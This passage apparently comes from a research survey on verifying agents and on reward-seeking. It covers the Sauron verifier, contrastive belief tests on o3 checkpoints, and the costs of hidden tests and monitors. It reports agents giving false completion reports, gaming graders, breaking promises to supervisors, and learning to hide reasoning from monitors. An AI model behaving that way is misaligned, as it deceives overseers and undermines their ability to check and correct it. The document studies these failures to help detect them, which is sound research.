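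In one example, an agent had updated a household budget and replied that the report was done. One criterion was that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data. Sauron's investigator found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved. It submitted a claim for each figure, with the location of the evidence. A separate component confirmed each claim against its source, and another then accepted the verdict that the criterion was not met. Simple values are compared exactly, while a language model judges claims that need interpretation and is given only the claim and the passage cited for it.

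The team tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks that people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron's F1 at finding unmet criteria was 0.96. Gandalf, the verifier introduced in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), scored 0.92. Sauron cost about $3 per task and Gandalf about $3.90.

Sauron's lead was much larger when the researchers planted failures, including false reports and simulated reward hacking, and paired each with a clean version:

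| Verifier | Planted failures caught | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf, as released | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, given the full trace | 74% | 7% |

Gandalf did much better with the trace, but it still missed many conflicts between the agent's actions and the contents of the final state. This agrees with the evidence from customer-service transcripts that a judge can be given the facts and still fail to use them.

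Access to the trace still accounts for most of Sauron's accuracy. Its F1 fell by 0.15 without the trace, on a smaller set of criteria. Removing the step that confirms claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so that step is the one to reconsider on a tight budget.

Sauron's judgments differed from the human graders' on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these differences were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. Better evidence therefore removes most mistakes in applying a rule, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is the right one.

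All the personal-assistant tasks came from one agent, which had not been trained to get past Sauron. Sanayei and colleagues leave using Sauron as a training reward to future work, so the 97% figure is little evidence of how well Sauron would work against a system optimised to get past it.

### Learning to aim at the grader

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it generally bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward. A model can exploit a particular weakness in its grader without having this broader tendency. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

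Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

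rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative.

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The test needs an opposing authority because a model told only about the grader's preferences might assume that users share them. Højmark and colleagues also ran versions that replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

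The team then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the documents for both columns, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it behave much better, but that improvement might disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading.

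The team tested the method on models trained to please the grader, users or leadership, and it usually identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the original model already did. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points on one style choice, up from 33 before that training.

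The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the rise was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The invented documents may also favour one authority in ways the team didn't notice. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce reward-seeking, but doesn't always do so.

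The variety of training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL*, an online post with a toy model of training, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

For example, if 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, 100 of them can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. With 500 kinds, only two can. In either case, all 1,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will reward. In the toy model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. If this holds for real models, developers face a trade-off, because they use varied tasks partly to stop models from learning narrow tricks.

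Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework could help test the hypothesis about variety, but it requires measuring how often the trait occurs. That is difficult for reward-seeking, which often leaves no visible sign in the work.

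### What the remedies cost

Hidden tests are the simplest remedy, but someone has to write them. SpecBench has an average of 93 per task, plus a complete reference program to show that they can all be passed. Hidden tests also stop being a fair check once someone uses them to choose between systems. If twenty agents would each pass half of all possible tests, and a developer picks the one that scores best on 93 independent hidden tests, that agent will score about 60% by luck.

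Moving hidden tests into the visible set has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. The extra tests help an agent that can do the work but needs to know what matters, not one that lacks the skill. *EvilGenie* found that a language model reading the code detected deliberate cheating better than hidden tests did.

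Updating the verifier, as the Qwen Team did with its monitor, requires continual review of the model's behaviour. A new shortcut earns reward until the reviewer finds it, and scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. Penalties can also fail to remove the behaviour they target. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide the evidence. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes the grader rewards.

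Several independent checks are harder to exploit than one, but each added check costs money to run and, like each extra reading of a proof, rejects some good work. Two language models may also share a blind spot, as Nvidia's olympiad graders and the outside jury did. Training against a pair of checks rewards any exploit that gets past both, so such exploits can become more common even if neither check changes.
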